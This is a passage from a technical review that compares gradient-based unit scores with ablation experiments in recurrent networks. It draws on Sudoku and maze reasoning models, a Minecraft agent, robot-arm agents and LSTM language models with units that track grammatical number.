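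The number of time steps ablated also matters, because a network can restore at the next step what an ablation removes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model consists of transformer layers, but like a recurrent network it carries its state, which has a high-level and a low-level part, from step to step. It refines its answer over as many as 16 steps. Zeroing the low-level state at any single step they tested lowered the share of correct cells by no more than 1 percentage point, but zeroing it at every step lowered the share by 19.3 points. Zeroing the high-level state at the last step alone lowered the share by 26.0 points, more than the 19.3 points lost by zeroing it at every step. The effect of ablating a unit throughout a sequence can therefore be larger or smaller than its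 single-step effects suggest.

In an LSTM, rankings by h score and by c score need separate ablations, each made at the point in the computation where the score is taken. Zeroing a unit of h_t leaves its cell intact, and the cell can produce nearly the same hidden value at the next step, so this ablation tests only the unit's output at step t. Zeroing the cell as well, before the next step, tests everything the unit passes on.

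Ablating growing groups, such as the top 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, shows how quickly damage accumulates. One can keep the original ranking or recompute the scores after each removal. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues found that recomputed scores agreed clearly better with measured importance in an image network than scores computed once. Recomputing makes sense when the aim is to find a good group, but the ablation then tests the whole procedure rather than the original ranking.

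The ablations should use different examples from those that produced the ranking and the averages for mean ablation. For an agent, this means holding out whole episodes, because neighbouring frames of one episode are almost identical. It also helps to split the held-out examples in half and rank the units by ablation effect in each half. If the two rankings agree poorly, poor agreement between the ablation effects and the scores may only reflect noisy measurements.

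### Controls

The random units should come from the same layer and time steps as the top-scoring ones. Without this control, the damage from removing a top-ranked group can be misleading, as it would have been in Rodrigues and Kang's experiments. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a state as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once, and ranked the features by activation. In a version of the model trained with full backpropagation through time, removing the top 50 features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 29.64 points, but removing 50 random features lowered it by 29.63, so the drop did not support the ranking.

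In the publicly released model, the losses on Sudoku were 3.63 points for the top features and 3.40 points for random ones. On mazes, they were 2.99 points for the top features and 3.35 points for random ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the loss in both conditions may come from the autoencoder, which replaces the state with an imperfect copy. The features were ranked by activation alone, so these results are not direct evidence against gradient-times-input scores.

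Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, used gradient times activation to score the steps in the written reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a transformer. They then zeroed the internal activations for the highest-scoring steps. As controls, they zeroed steps at matching positions in the same text. In the 70 cases where the two ablations gave different accuracy, zeroing the high-scoring steps did more harm in 33 and zeroing the controls did more in 37, so the scores did no better than chance. However, accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only when the final answer does, and a reasoning step covers far more activations than a single unit does.

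Two further controls are to rank the units by activation alone and by gradient alone, and to ablate the same number from the top of each list. If activation alone predicts the damage from ablation as well as the full score does, computing the gradient has not improved the ranking. Molchanov and colleagues compared several such rankings on image networks in 2016. Gradient times activation agreed best with ablation overall, ahead of activation and weight size, although a criterion based on second derivatives did better on ImageNet.

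Low-scoring units need ablations too, because some may matter despite their scores. A random sample of them must be fairly large. If 5 per cent of the low-scoring units matter, a sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a 95 per cent chance requires a sample of 59. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar case with a different method. One filter in a robot-arm agent appeared dead in an image generated to activate it as strongly as possible, but ablating it lowered the success rate from 81 to 72 per cent.

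### Rank correlation and top-k overlap

Suppose the ablations of six units give these invented results:

| Unit | Score | Rank by score | Ablation effect | Rank by effect | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 2 | 0.10 | 5 | −3 |
| C | 0.40 | 3 | 0.45 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 0.05 | 5 | 0.60 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 0.03 | 6 | 0.02 | 6 | 0 |

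Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well the two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With N units, no ties and a difference in rank d_i for each unit, *Speeding up convolutional networks pruning with coarse ranking* (2019) gives the formula as

```
r  =  1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (N (N² − 1))
   =  1 − 6 × 18 / (6 × 35)  =  0.49
```

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring units that are also among the k units with the largest effects. Here the top two units are A and B by score but A and E by effect, so the overlap is one half. B is a false alarm, with a score five times its effect, and E is a miss, with an effect twelve times its score. Ablating only the three highest-scoring units would expose the false alarm but miss E's effect.

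Neither result is good evidence for the scores. With six units, the correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and a random ranking has a 60 per cent chance of placing at least one of the top two units in its own top two.

In larger networks, the correlation can be high even when the ranking badly misplaces an important unit. If a ranking of a layer's 168 units is perfect except that it puts the most important unit last, the correlation is still 0.96, because every other unit is only one place out. When most units have almost no effect, their order is mostly noise, which lowers the correlation even if all the units that matter score highly. Reporting the overlap for several values of k, along with the largest effect found among low-scoring units, reveals both problems.

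Rankings by absolute score should be compared with absolute effects, and rankings by signed score with signed effects. Dai and colleagues found that removing a filter could raise the success rate of an agent that was performing below its best, so a large absolute effect does not always mean that the network needs the unit.

### Units that do the same work

Redundancy can hide units from the score as well as from single ablations. Take two units that feed the same saturated function, y = tanh(3(a + b)), with a = b = 1:

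| Units set to zero | y | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99999 | none |
| a | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| a and b | 0 | 1.0 |

Each unit's score is about 0.00007, far below even the small effect of removing one unit. By both measures, neither unit seems to matter much, but removing both takes away the whole output. Setting a to zero and recomputing the scores helps only a little. The score of b rises 400-fold to 0.03, while the effect of then removing b is 0.995.

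Testing every pair would expose this kind of redundancy, but the film-review LSTM has 336 state values per word, which makes 56,280 pairs at a single step, and larger groups would add many more. A faster check is to ablate all the low-scoring units at once. If the network still works, they are probably dispensable. If it fails, one can split the group in half, test each half and continue with any half whose ablation does damage. When neither half does much damage alone, as in the example, the units in one half can replace those in the other.

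Mean ablation is again the safer choice for large groups. Removing random groups of the same size shows how much damage to expect from group size alone.

### From a changed logit to a changed choice

Ablating part of a network can change its logits without changing whether it succeeds at its task. This happened with VPT (Video PreTraining), a transformer that plays the video game Minecraft and has 64 attention heads and a memory of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. In *Mining the Diamond Miner* (2023), Joseph and colleagues replaced the output of each head with its average, one head at a time. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretability in Action* that ablating one head in the first layer in this experiment significantly changed the difference between the logits for attacking and not attacking, but did not affect whether the agent completed its task.

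Jucys and colleagues then tested individual attention outputs on a 300-frame recording in which the agent punches a villager that it has mistaken for a tree, then looks up to chop logs. On every frame, they zeroed each of the 8,192 outputs separately. The most influential outputs in the first layer belonged to the same head as in the earlier study. But no single ablation noticeably changed the probability of attacking unless the agent was already uncertain whether to attack.

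The size of the margin explains at least part of this. With a tree straight ahead, the agent often attacks with a probability above 99.99 per cent. Lowering the logit difference by 1 reduces a probability of 99.99 per cent to 99.97 per cent, but reduces 50 per cent to 27 per cent. Jucys and colleagues argue that this scaling is not the whole explanation, because changes in log-probability showed almost the same pattern. But log-probability also flattens out near 100 per cent, so their argument holds only for frames where the probability of attacking was close to zero. Measuring changes in the logits on the confident frames would show whether scaling is the whole explanation.

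Concluding that an ablation does not affect task completion also requires enough episodes to detect an effect. VPT obtains an iron pickaxe in about 80 per cent of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the iron pickaxe rate from 80 to 70 per cent, an experiment needs about 290 episodes with the ablation and 290 without it. For the same chance of detecting a drop in the diamond pickaxe rate from 2 to 1 per cent, it needs about 2,300 of each. One episode takes roughly 15 minutes of processor time, so 2,300 episodes take about 575 hours. Even then, changes that occur only in rare situations may not affect the success rate measurably, which is one reason Jucys and colleagues relied mainly on action probabilities.

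Behaviour can also change a lot while an averaged measure of the output barely changes. Rodrigues and Kang tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on mazes of 30 by 30 cells, in which it has to mark a path from start to goal. Zeroing the high-level state at every step lowered the share of correctly predicted cells by only 0.8 percentage points, but the share of mazes with a valid path fell by 32.5 points. Cell accuracy stayed high because most cells are walls or open floor that the model copies from the input, but a few wrong cells can break a path. A test of behavioural importance should therefore record the target quantity, the network's choices and its success at the whole task.

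### Feedback through the environment

An agent's actions change what it observes later. Suppose a hidden unit makes an agent turn left at step 3, and at step 10 the agent sees a door and opens it. If the agent no longer remembers the turn, the unit's score for the decision to open the door is close to zero. But without the unit, the agent would have turned right and never seen the door.

The gradient usually leaves out effects that pass through the environment, because it is computed only through the agent's network. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, gives the example of an agent that turns on a light and so changes the activity of its own visual units, although no connection inside its network carries the effect. Backpropagation cannot follow such a path through most environments because they are not differentiable.

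The draft's solution is to train a second recurrent network to imitate the game CoinRun, then backpropagate through the agent and the imitation together. The resulting gradients include the effects of actions on later observations, but their accuracy depends on the imitation, which sometimes continued the game after the agent had reached the coin that should end it. As a check on the method, the draft reports that replacing the agent's internal response to a deadly buzzsaw with its response to a harmless box makes the agent jump onto buzzsaws much more often, but it gives no figures.

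Ablations can separate the two paths without a simulator. In a replay, the agent receives a recorded series of observations whatever it does, as in the VPT experiment. An ablation can then affect later behaviour only through the agent's memory, so replay is the right test for an ordinary gradient score. In a live run, the agent's changed actions also change its observations. A large effect in the live run and a small one in replay suggest feedback through the environment.

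The environment can also hide an effect. If removing a unit changes the logits at one step and makes a robot arm drift to one side, the agent may detect the error in the next camera image and correct it, so the arm still reaches its target.

### A robot arm with constant memory

Dai and colleagues tested whether agents needed their LSTM memory at all. They trained agents in simulation to move one of two robot arms, Fetch or Jaco, to a target using camera images. Some agents also received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints. Half trained with domain randomisation, in which the colours and textures of everything except the target changed at every step, to help them cope with unfamiliar scenes.

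For the ablation, Dai and colleagues set the hidden and cell states to their averages from normal runs. They avoided zeros because the rest of the network might have come to rely on a constant offset from the memory. The current image must still have reached the output, since some agents kept succeeding almost every time. These are the shares of targets that the agents reached within 20 steps, averaged over the trained networks:

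| Robot | Randomised colours | Joint data | Normal memory | Constant memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | no | no | 100% | 98.8% |
| Fetch | no | yes | 100% | 99.0% |
| Fetch | yes | no | 98.3% | 65.8% |
| Fetch | yes | yes | 99.7% | 83.8% |
| Jaco | no | no | 99.5% | 91.9% |
| Jaco | no | yes | 99.5% | 94.3% |
| Jaco | yes | no | 65.0% | 42.2% |
| Jaco | yes | yes | 99.1% | 74.6% |

Freezing the whole memory is a quick first test of whether there is any behavioural effect to attribute to individual units. The Fetch agents trained without randomisation hardly needed a changing memory, but some of their memory units could still have large gradient scores because of their average values alone. Agents trained with randomisation lost 16 to 33 percentage points when their memory was frozen, so their memory units are worth ranking.

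Success within 20 steps is a lenient measure because an agent that takes a longer route can still pass. The test also shows only that the memory matters, not which units are responsible. Resetting the LSTM's weights instead, to values from early in training, did little harm to most agents, including ones that depended on their memory. Barely trained recurrent weights can apparently carry useful information, so resetting the weights is no substitute for ablating the state.

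### Zeroing and patching a recurrent state

In the maze task, the importance of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's low-level state depended on the replacement value. Besides zeroing each state, Rodrigues and Kang replaced it with the corresponding state from a run on another maze. Without any intervention, the model found a valid path in 92 to 94 per cent of mazes. The interventions changed that share by the following numbers of percentage points:

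| Intervention | High-level state | Low-level state |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed at one step, largest loss | −38.5 | no worse than −4.5 |
| Zeroed at every step | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Replaced from another maze at one step, largest loss | −26 | −56 |

The low-level state appears to have a minor role under zero ablation, but patching it from another maze at any step from the fourth onwards lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the low-level state carries the path while the model computes it. The high-level state mattered mainly at the last step, when the model reads its answer from it.

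Zeroing the low-level state probably does so little because the model adds the high-level state and the maze itself to it at each update. If the low-level state is zero, the model still has the maze and can work out the path again. A state from another maze gives it a wrong path to start from, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. The large effect of patching therefore shows that the low-level state can change the answer, but not that the model would fail without it. Replacing the state with its average over many mazes would help to test whether the model needs it, since an average carries no particular wrong path.

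On Sudoku, a patched state can almost completely override the original puzzle. Replacing the high-level state at the last step with one from another puzzle lowered the share of correct cells from 78.3 per cent to 11.6 per cent. This is close to chance, since two unrelated solutions agree on about one cell in nine. The changed answers moved towards the other puzzle's constraints.

Rodrigues and Kang intervened on whole states and did not compute gradient scores, but their maze results affect the choice of score. The plain score estimates the effect of zeroing, so even a perfectly accurate one would probably make the low-level state look unimportant. Attribution patching with values from another maze would estimate the much larger effect of substituting those values, but its linear estimate would be less reliable because the replacement is a large change.

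## Results on small LSTMs whose workings are known

In a network small enough to understand completely, one can compare scores with what the network computes, as well as with ablations. Two studies of LSTMs do this. Both score inputs, not units, but the gradient reaches the inputs through the same gates and states. With δ as in the backward recursion, the gradient for an input vector is

```
dy/dx_t  =  W_iᵀ δi_t + W_fᵀ δf_t + W_oᵀ δo_t + W_gᵀ δg_t
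```

The gradient for the previous hidden state, h_{t−1}, contains the same four δ vectors, multiplied by the recurrent weights V, plus a term for any direct effect h_{t−1} has on the output. If the gates and candidate values at step t are all saturated, the δ vectors are close to zero, so the input at step t has a score near zero, as does h_{t−1} unless it affects the output directly. A cell with an open forget gate can still have a large score.

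### Layer-wise relevance propagation and its rules for gates

Both studies compare gradient times input with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts with the value of the output and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that feed it:

```
R_i  =  Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) R_j
```

Here z_j is the total input to unit j, including its bias, and a_i w_ij is the part that comes from unit i. Relevance passes unchanged through activation functions such as tanh. In practice, a small constant added to z_j prevents division by zero.

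To compare this rule with the gradient, write each relevance as the unit's activation times a multiplier m. The two backward passes are then

```
LRP:        m_i  =  Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · m_j
gradient:   m_i  =  Σ_j w_ij · f'(z_j) · m_j
```

For a ReLU, a_j/z_j and f′(z_j) are both 1 when the unit is active and both 0 when it is not, so LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input. For a tanh, the two quantities differ. At z_j = 3, a_j/z_j is 0.33 and f′(z_j) is 0.01. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a_j/z_j is the average slope between zero and z_j, so LRP is less affected by saturation.

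Shrikumar and colleagues proved that LRP is equivalent to gradient times input for piecewise linear activations. Their later paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), omits that condition, and Arras and colleagues call the unconditional claim inaccurate. The two methods are equivalent only if the network has no nonlinearities other than ReLUs and max pooling, and LRP's small constant is zero. An LSTM has tanhs, sigmoids and products, so its LRP scores differ from gradient times input.

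Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also needs a rule for products of a gate and a signal. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) introduced the LRP-all rule, which gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, by setting how much of the signal gets through. The rule treats the gate as a fixed weight, whereas the gradient also includes the path through the gate. Other rules divide the relevance equally (LRP-half), or in proportion to the values of the gate and signal (LRP-prop) or their absolute values (LRP-abs).

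LRP-all cannot detect an input that acts only by opening a gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* with a simple game in which coins count only after the player picks up a moneybag. They trained a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward. The LSTM stored the moneybag in memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. LRP-all gave the moneybag no relevance, while LRP-half and LRP-prop both detected it.

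### Adding and subtracting with one unit

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. The input at each step was a vector with two coordinates. At two random steps, one coordinate held a number to use and the second was zero. At all other steps, the second coordinate held a number to ignore. For addition, the numbers were positive or negative, with absolute values between 0.5 and 1. For subtraction, they were all between 0.5 and 1. The network had only 17 weights and biases and a linear output layer.

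They kept 50 networks per task with a mean squared error below 0.0001 and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 steps. If a method recovers the calculation, its scores at the two relevant steps should correlate perfectly with the numbers there (negatively for the number being subtracted), and its scores at the other steps should be zero.

Besides gradient times input and LRP, they tested occlusion, which zeroes one input vector at a time, and contextual decomposition. Contextual decomposition, introduced by Murdoch and colleagues, splits the hidden state into the contribution of a chosen word or phrase and the contribution of everything else. There is no unique way to divide the tanh or sigmoid of a sum among its terms, so the method averages what each term adds over the possible orders of adding them. In tanh(3 + 3), for example, each 3 gets half the result. According to *LSTMs Compose (and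 Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), the split is approximate, and interactions between the chosen words and everything else are counted in the contribution of everything else.

The table gives average correlations with the two numbers and the share of the total absolute score at their positions:

| Method | Addition: first number | Second number | Share | Subtraction: first number | Second number | Share |
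|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
| LRP-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 | −0.99 | 99% |
| LRP-half | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP-prop | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |
| LRP-abs | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |

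Only gradient times input and LRP-all pass both tests. LRP-prop and LRP-abs do little better on subtraction than spreading the score evenly, which would put about 15 per cent of it at the two positions. LRP-half probably fails because it halves a stored number's relevance at every forget gate, leaving about a thousandth after ten steps. The halving would also explain why LRP-half does worse on the first number, which the network stores for longer.

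Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates make its approximation inaccurate. The method's treatment of interactions may also contribute, since a number gets its minus sign only because another number came before it.

Subtraction is an easy test for gradient times input because the correct output is linear in each number. Arras and colleagues regard passing it as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder tasks. Even on these simple tasks, LRP-all did worse when the LSTM had more memory cells.

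### Why occlusion fails at subtraction

Occlusion is an ablation of the input, so its failure here suggests that ablation may not be a reliable standard for judging scores. Arras and colleagues call occlusion unreliable in this case and suggest that removing a relevant number disrupts the network because every training input contained two. But three quarters of occlusion's total score comes from steps whose removal leaves both relevant numbers in place.

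A likely reason is that no all-zero vector appeared in training. Zero is in the middle of the range of numbers in the addition task but outside the range in the subtraction task. Suppose the forget gate is σ(20s − 4), where s is the sum of the two coordinates. In training, s is always between 0.5 and 1, so the gate stays above 0.997 and the cell keeps its value. Replacing a vector with zeros lowers the gate to 0.02 and erases almost everything in memory, even if the number in that vector should be ignored.

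In this invented example, occlusion correctly measures the effect of an all-zero vector, but the network would never receive one in the task. Gradient times input gives the expected answer only because the saturated gate hides the effect. At s = 0.5, the method estimates that zeroing the vector would remove about 2 per cent of the stored value, but it would remove 98 per cent. The success of gradient times input at subtraction is therefore no evidence that it can detect effects that pass through gates.

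Replacing each number with 0.75, the middle of its range, would avoid the problem. The changed sequence is still a normal input for the subtraction task, which the network solves with a typical error of about 0.01. Replacing a number the network should ignore would therefore change the output very little, and replacing the number being subtracted would change it by about the difference between that number and 0.75. So the problem comes from using zeros as replacements, not from ablation itself. Li and Janson call this problem spoofing, and it can affect ablations of hidden and cell units in the same way.

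### Two hand-built networks for the same task

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several LSTMs by hand. Two of them decide whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other letters in between. The string "acb" counts because it has an a before a b. Both networks classify every string correctly.

The counter network has seven cells. Four count how often each letter has appeared, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier letter. The forget gates are always open, so the counts persist. The input gate of the cell that counts pair-completing b's opens only if an a has already appeared. The output for "true" is the sum of the three pair counters' hidden values.

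The finite-state network moves from state to state as it reads each letter. It has one unit for each combination of state and latest letter, and only one unit is active at a time. The forget gates are always closed, so no cell keeps its value for more than one step. The active hidden unit carries all memory of earlier letters and determines which input gates can open at the next step.

In the counter network, the letters that formed a pair generally got positive scores from gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, and the other letters got zero. Gradient times input and occlusion gave both a's in "aacb" a score of zero, because either a is enough to form a pair with the b. LRP never credited the first letter of a pair, which, like the moneybag, acts only through a gate.

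In the finite-state network, gradient times input and LRP marked only the last letter when used to explain the predicted class. Occlusion was also misleading, because an all-zero input returns this network to its starting state, as if the string began with the next letter. In "aacb", zeroing the c has the same effect as giving the network only the b. The prediction changes, so the c gets a score even though it belongs to no pair, while zeroing the first a has no effect.

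### Tracing the failure through the gates

In the finite-state network with candidate values of 0.762 and gate weights scaled by 50, the active hidden unit always has the value tanh(0.762), or 0.642. When the network reads the final b of "acb", the input gate of the unit for "pair found" receives 100 × 0.642 from the active unit and −50 from its bias, 14.2 in total. The sigmoid is then within a millionth of 1, with a slope of about 0.0000007.

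In the backward pass, the last hidden unit scores 0.642, which is exactly the effect of zeroing it. The gradient then passes through the saturated gate to the hidden unit that was active one step earlier, which reduces the gradient to 0.00003 and that unit's score to 0.00002. But zeroing that unit would close the gate and remove the whole output of 0.642. Each further step back passes through another such gate and shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 30,000. The scores therefore miss nearly all the memory units that the answer depends on, and every letter except the last.

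The counter network can avoid this because a completed pair stays in its cell, and the gradient reaches that cell through open forget gates without shrinking. But the first letter of the pair still acts through an input gate, so its score depends on how saturated that gate is. Hao varied the factor u, which sets the size of each count to tanh(u), and used u = 0.7 in the main tests. For the string "accb", the network's weights imply the following values for the hidden unit that counts a's, just before the final b:

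| u | Value of the unit | Input gate for the b | Output | Score of the unit | Effect of zeroing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 5.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.9997 | 0.58 | 0.008 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 1.0000 | 0.64 | 0.00002 | 0.64 |

The unit has the same function in every row, and zeroing it always removes the whole output, but its score falls from 35 times the effect of zeroing it to about 1/30,000 of that effect. Three of the four versions classify this string correctly, but at u = 0.6 the output is too low. At Hao's setting of u = 0.7, the gate is open but still steep enough for the gradient to pass, so the good scores for the first letters of pairs depend partly on the choice of u.

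At u = 8, gradient times input gave zero for every letter, because the candidate values were saturated as well. The pair counter's cell, which has a value of 1 at the last step, still gets a score of about half its effect. So in the same network, gradient times input can give zero for every input but a nonzero score for a cell that stores their result.

Hao built two further networks. One uses a single cell with open gates to compare the numbers of a's and b's, and its gradient-times-input scores fully matched expectations. The other predicts which bracket should close next, and its gradient scores were all zero because of saturation.

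### The deletion test

Hao also deleted the highest-scoring letter from a string, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no pair remained. The deletions avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the shortened string is always valid. The table gives the average percentage of the string deleted over 100 strings, so lower is better:

| Method | Counter network | Finite-state network |
|---|---|---|
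| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient alone | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Gradient times input did about as well as occlusion in the counter network but no better than a random order in the finite-state network. Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result in one and did little better than chance in the other. Both networks had the same task and the same correct answers, so the difference comes from how each network stores and uses its memory. Accurate scores for one LSTM are therefore not enough reason to trust the scores for another, even if the two always give the same answers.

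Hao cites earlier work showing that trained LSTMs learn to use cells as counters, but the mechanism in a given trained network is usually unknown. Forget gates that stay near 1 suggest that the network stores information as the counter network does. If the network instead keeps rewriting its memory through saturated input gates, researchers need to ablate units at early steps directly.

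## Results on trained language models and agents

Researchers can ablate every unit of a moderately sized trained language model, one at a time. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) did this in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, using an English LSTM trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. The network has two layers of 650 units each. Another group later traced gradients through the same network on the same kind of sentence, so the two methods' results can be compared unit by unit.

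### Two units that carry grammatical number

An English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "The boy near the cars greets". Lakretz and colleagues gave the network the words before the verb and counted its prediction as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and measured accuracy again.

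Only two units, numbers 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy close to chance when the two nouns differed in number. A dash in the table marks a drop of less than 10 per cent, for which Lakretz and colleagues give no figure:

| Sentence | Intact network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
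| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| Natural sentences from a corpus | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural and unit 988 when it is singular. The last row shows how much the choice of examples affects a ranking. Ablations on the natural sentences alone would have found unit 776 but missed unit 988.

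When the verb directly follows the subject, zeroing either unit has little effect on accuracy. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units in the second layer that store the grammatical number of the most recent noun. Zeroing all ten together lowered accuracy on these easy sentences significantly more than zeroing random groups of ten. Zeroing one unit at a time had not shown this effect, because the other units can compensate.

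Lakretz and colleagues did not compute gradient scores, but the network's structure determines some of them. At the word before the verb, the second layer's hidden units feed a linear output layer, so their scores for the difference between the two verb forms' logits equal the effects of zeroing them at that word. The cells' scores are less accurate. After a singular subject, unit 988's cell value, c, stays below −1 until the verb. Its score at the last step is the effect of zeroing it multiplied by 2c/sinh(2c), which is less than 55 per cent of that effect.

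Unit 1150's activity rises between subject and verb and drops sharply afterwards, and it appears to control when units 776 and 988 hold their values. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below. It therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, both values where the sigmoid is flat. If the gates are saturated, a gradient score will underestimate unit 1150's effect, as it did for the gate-opening units in Hao's hand-built networks.

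The ablations do not establish how important unit 1150 is by itself. Zeroing it alone did not have an effect comparable to zeroing units 776 and 988. On most sentence types with an intervening noun, however, zeroing it together with the other units that tracked sentence structure did significantly more damage than zeroing random groups of the same size.

### Influence paths through the same network

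Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, used the same trained network and the same sets of sentences. Their target quantity was the output score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To trace how the subject's grammatical number affects this difference, they split its influence among all the paths through the network.

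They began with the subject's word vector x and a number-neutral version x₀, halfway between the vectors for the singular and plural forms. For each path through the nodes n₁ to n_k, they multiplied the local derivatives and averaged the product over points on the line from x₀ to x:

```
path influence  =  (x − x₀) · average of [ ∂n₁/∂x · ∂n₂/∂n₁ · … · ∂y/∂n_k ]
```

The plain score measures what a unit's whole present value contributes relative to zero, while path influence measures only the contribution of the part that depends on the subject's number, relative to the neutral version. Path influence also averages gradients instead of using a single one, and it follows one route, while the plain score combines all routes from the unit to the output. The influences of all paths add up to the change in the target between the neutral and actual sentences, as with integrated gradients. The influences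 of all paths through one unit at one step add up to that unit's conductance for this change of input.

For sentences like "The boy near the cars greets", the network has 6,946 paths between its main components. One path carried 10 per cent of the total positive influence when the subject was singular and 5 per cent when it was plural. It runs through the first layer's candidate values, cell state and hidden state to the second layer's candidate values. It then follows the second layer's cell state from word to word and reaches the output through the hidden state.

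Lu and colleagues then divided the cell-state part of this path among the layer's 650 units. Neurons 125 and 337 consistently had the most influence. Lakretz and colleagues number the second layer's units from 651, so neuron 125, counting from zero, is their unit 776 and neuron 337 is their unit 988. Lu and colleagues confirm the match but list the two pairs in the opposite order. A pair drawn at random from the layer would have had a 1 in 210,925 chance of matching.

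This is good evidence that a gradient method can find the most important units of a trained LSTM. It provides little evidence about the rest of the ranking, because Lu and colleagues did not compare the influence of the other 648 units with their ablation effects. They also looked at individual units only along the strongest path. A unit like 1150, which acts by changing other units' gates, does not appear separately on that path.

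To test the path itself, Lu and colleagues replaced the activations of selected components with their averages. The accuracies, averaged over all four combinations of singular and plural nouns, were:

| Components left to vary | "The boy near the car greets" | "The boy near the car kindly greets" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 96% |
| All except the subject's main path | 51% | 55% |
| All except the other noun's main path | 93% | 99% |
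| Only the subject's main path | 70% | 69% |

Without the subject's path, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the network needs that path. With that path alone, the network kept only about half of its advantage over chance (20 of 37 percentage points in the first column and 19 of 46 in the second). Lu and colleagues conclude that the main paths account for most of the network's handling of number, which somewhat overstates the result in the last row. The test also changed whole vectors of candidate values, so it does not confirm the influence of the two units separately.

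### Where ablation and influence disagree

Lu and colleagues report that both units are influential for both singular and plural subjects, but in the ablations each unit mattered for only one of the two. They suggest that zero may not represent a neutral grammatical number in this network, and a small invented example supports this.

Suppose a unit has the value −0.8 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one. Let its output weight to the singular verb form minus that to the plural form be −3. The number-neutral value is then −0.4, halfway between the two:

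| Subject | Value | Gradient of correct minus wrong | Plain score | Score measured from −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | −0.8 | −3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Plural | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |

After a plural subject, zeroing the unit changes nothing because it is already zero. But that zero still carries the information that the subject is not singular, and the last column includes this effect. Like the unit in the example, each real unit is strongly active for only one grammatical number. A plain gradient-times-input score would probably agree with the ablations here and not with the influence paths, because it and the ablations both use a baseline of zero.

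The methods also give different results for short sentences. Lu and colleagues found that the same two neurons, units 776 and 988, dominate when the verb directly follows the subject, and call them the only neurons important for agreement in that case. But zeroing either one barely affects accuracy on those sentences, probably because both contribute to the logit difference and the other units still leave a large enough margin for the right answer without them. Zeroing the ten short-range units as a group does affect accuracy, which conflicts with the claim that no other neurons are important.

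### Output weight times activity in Italian networks

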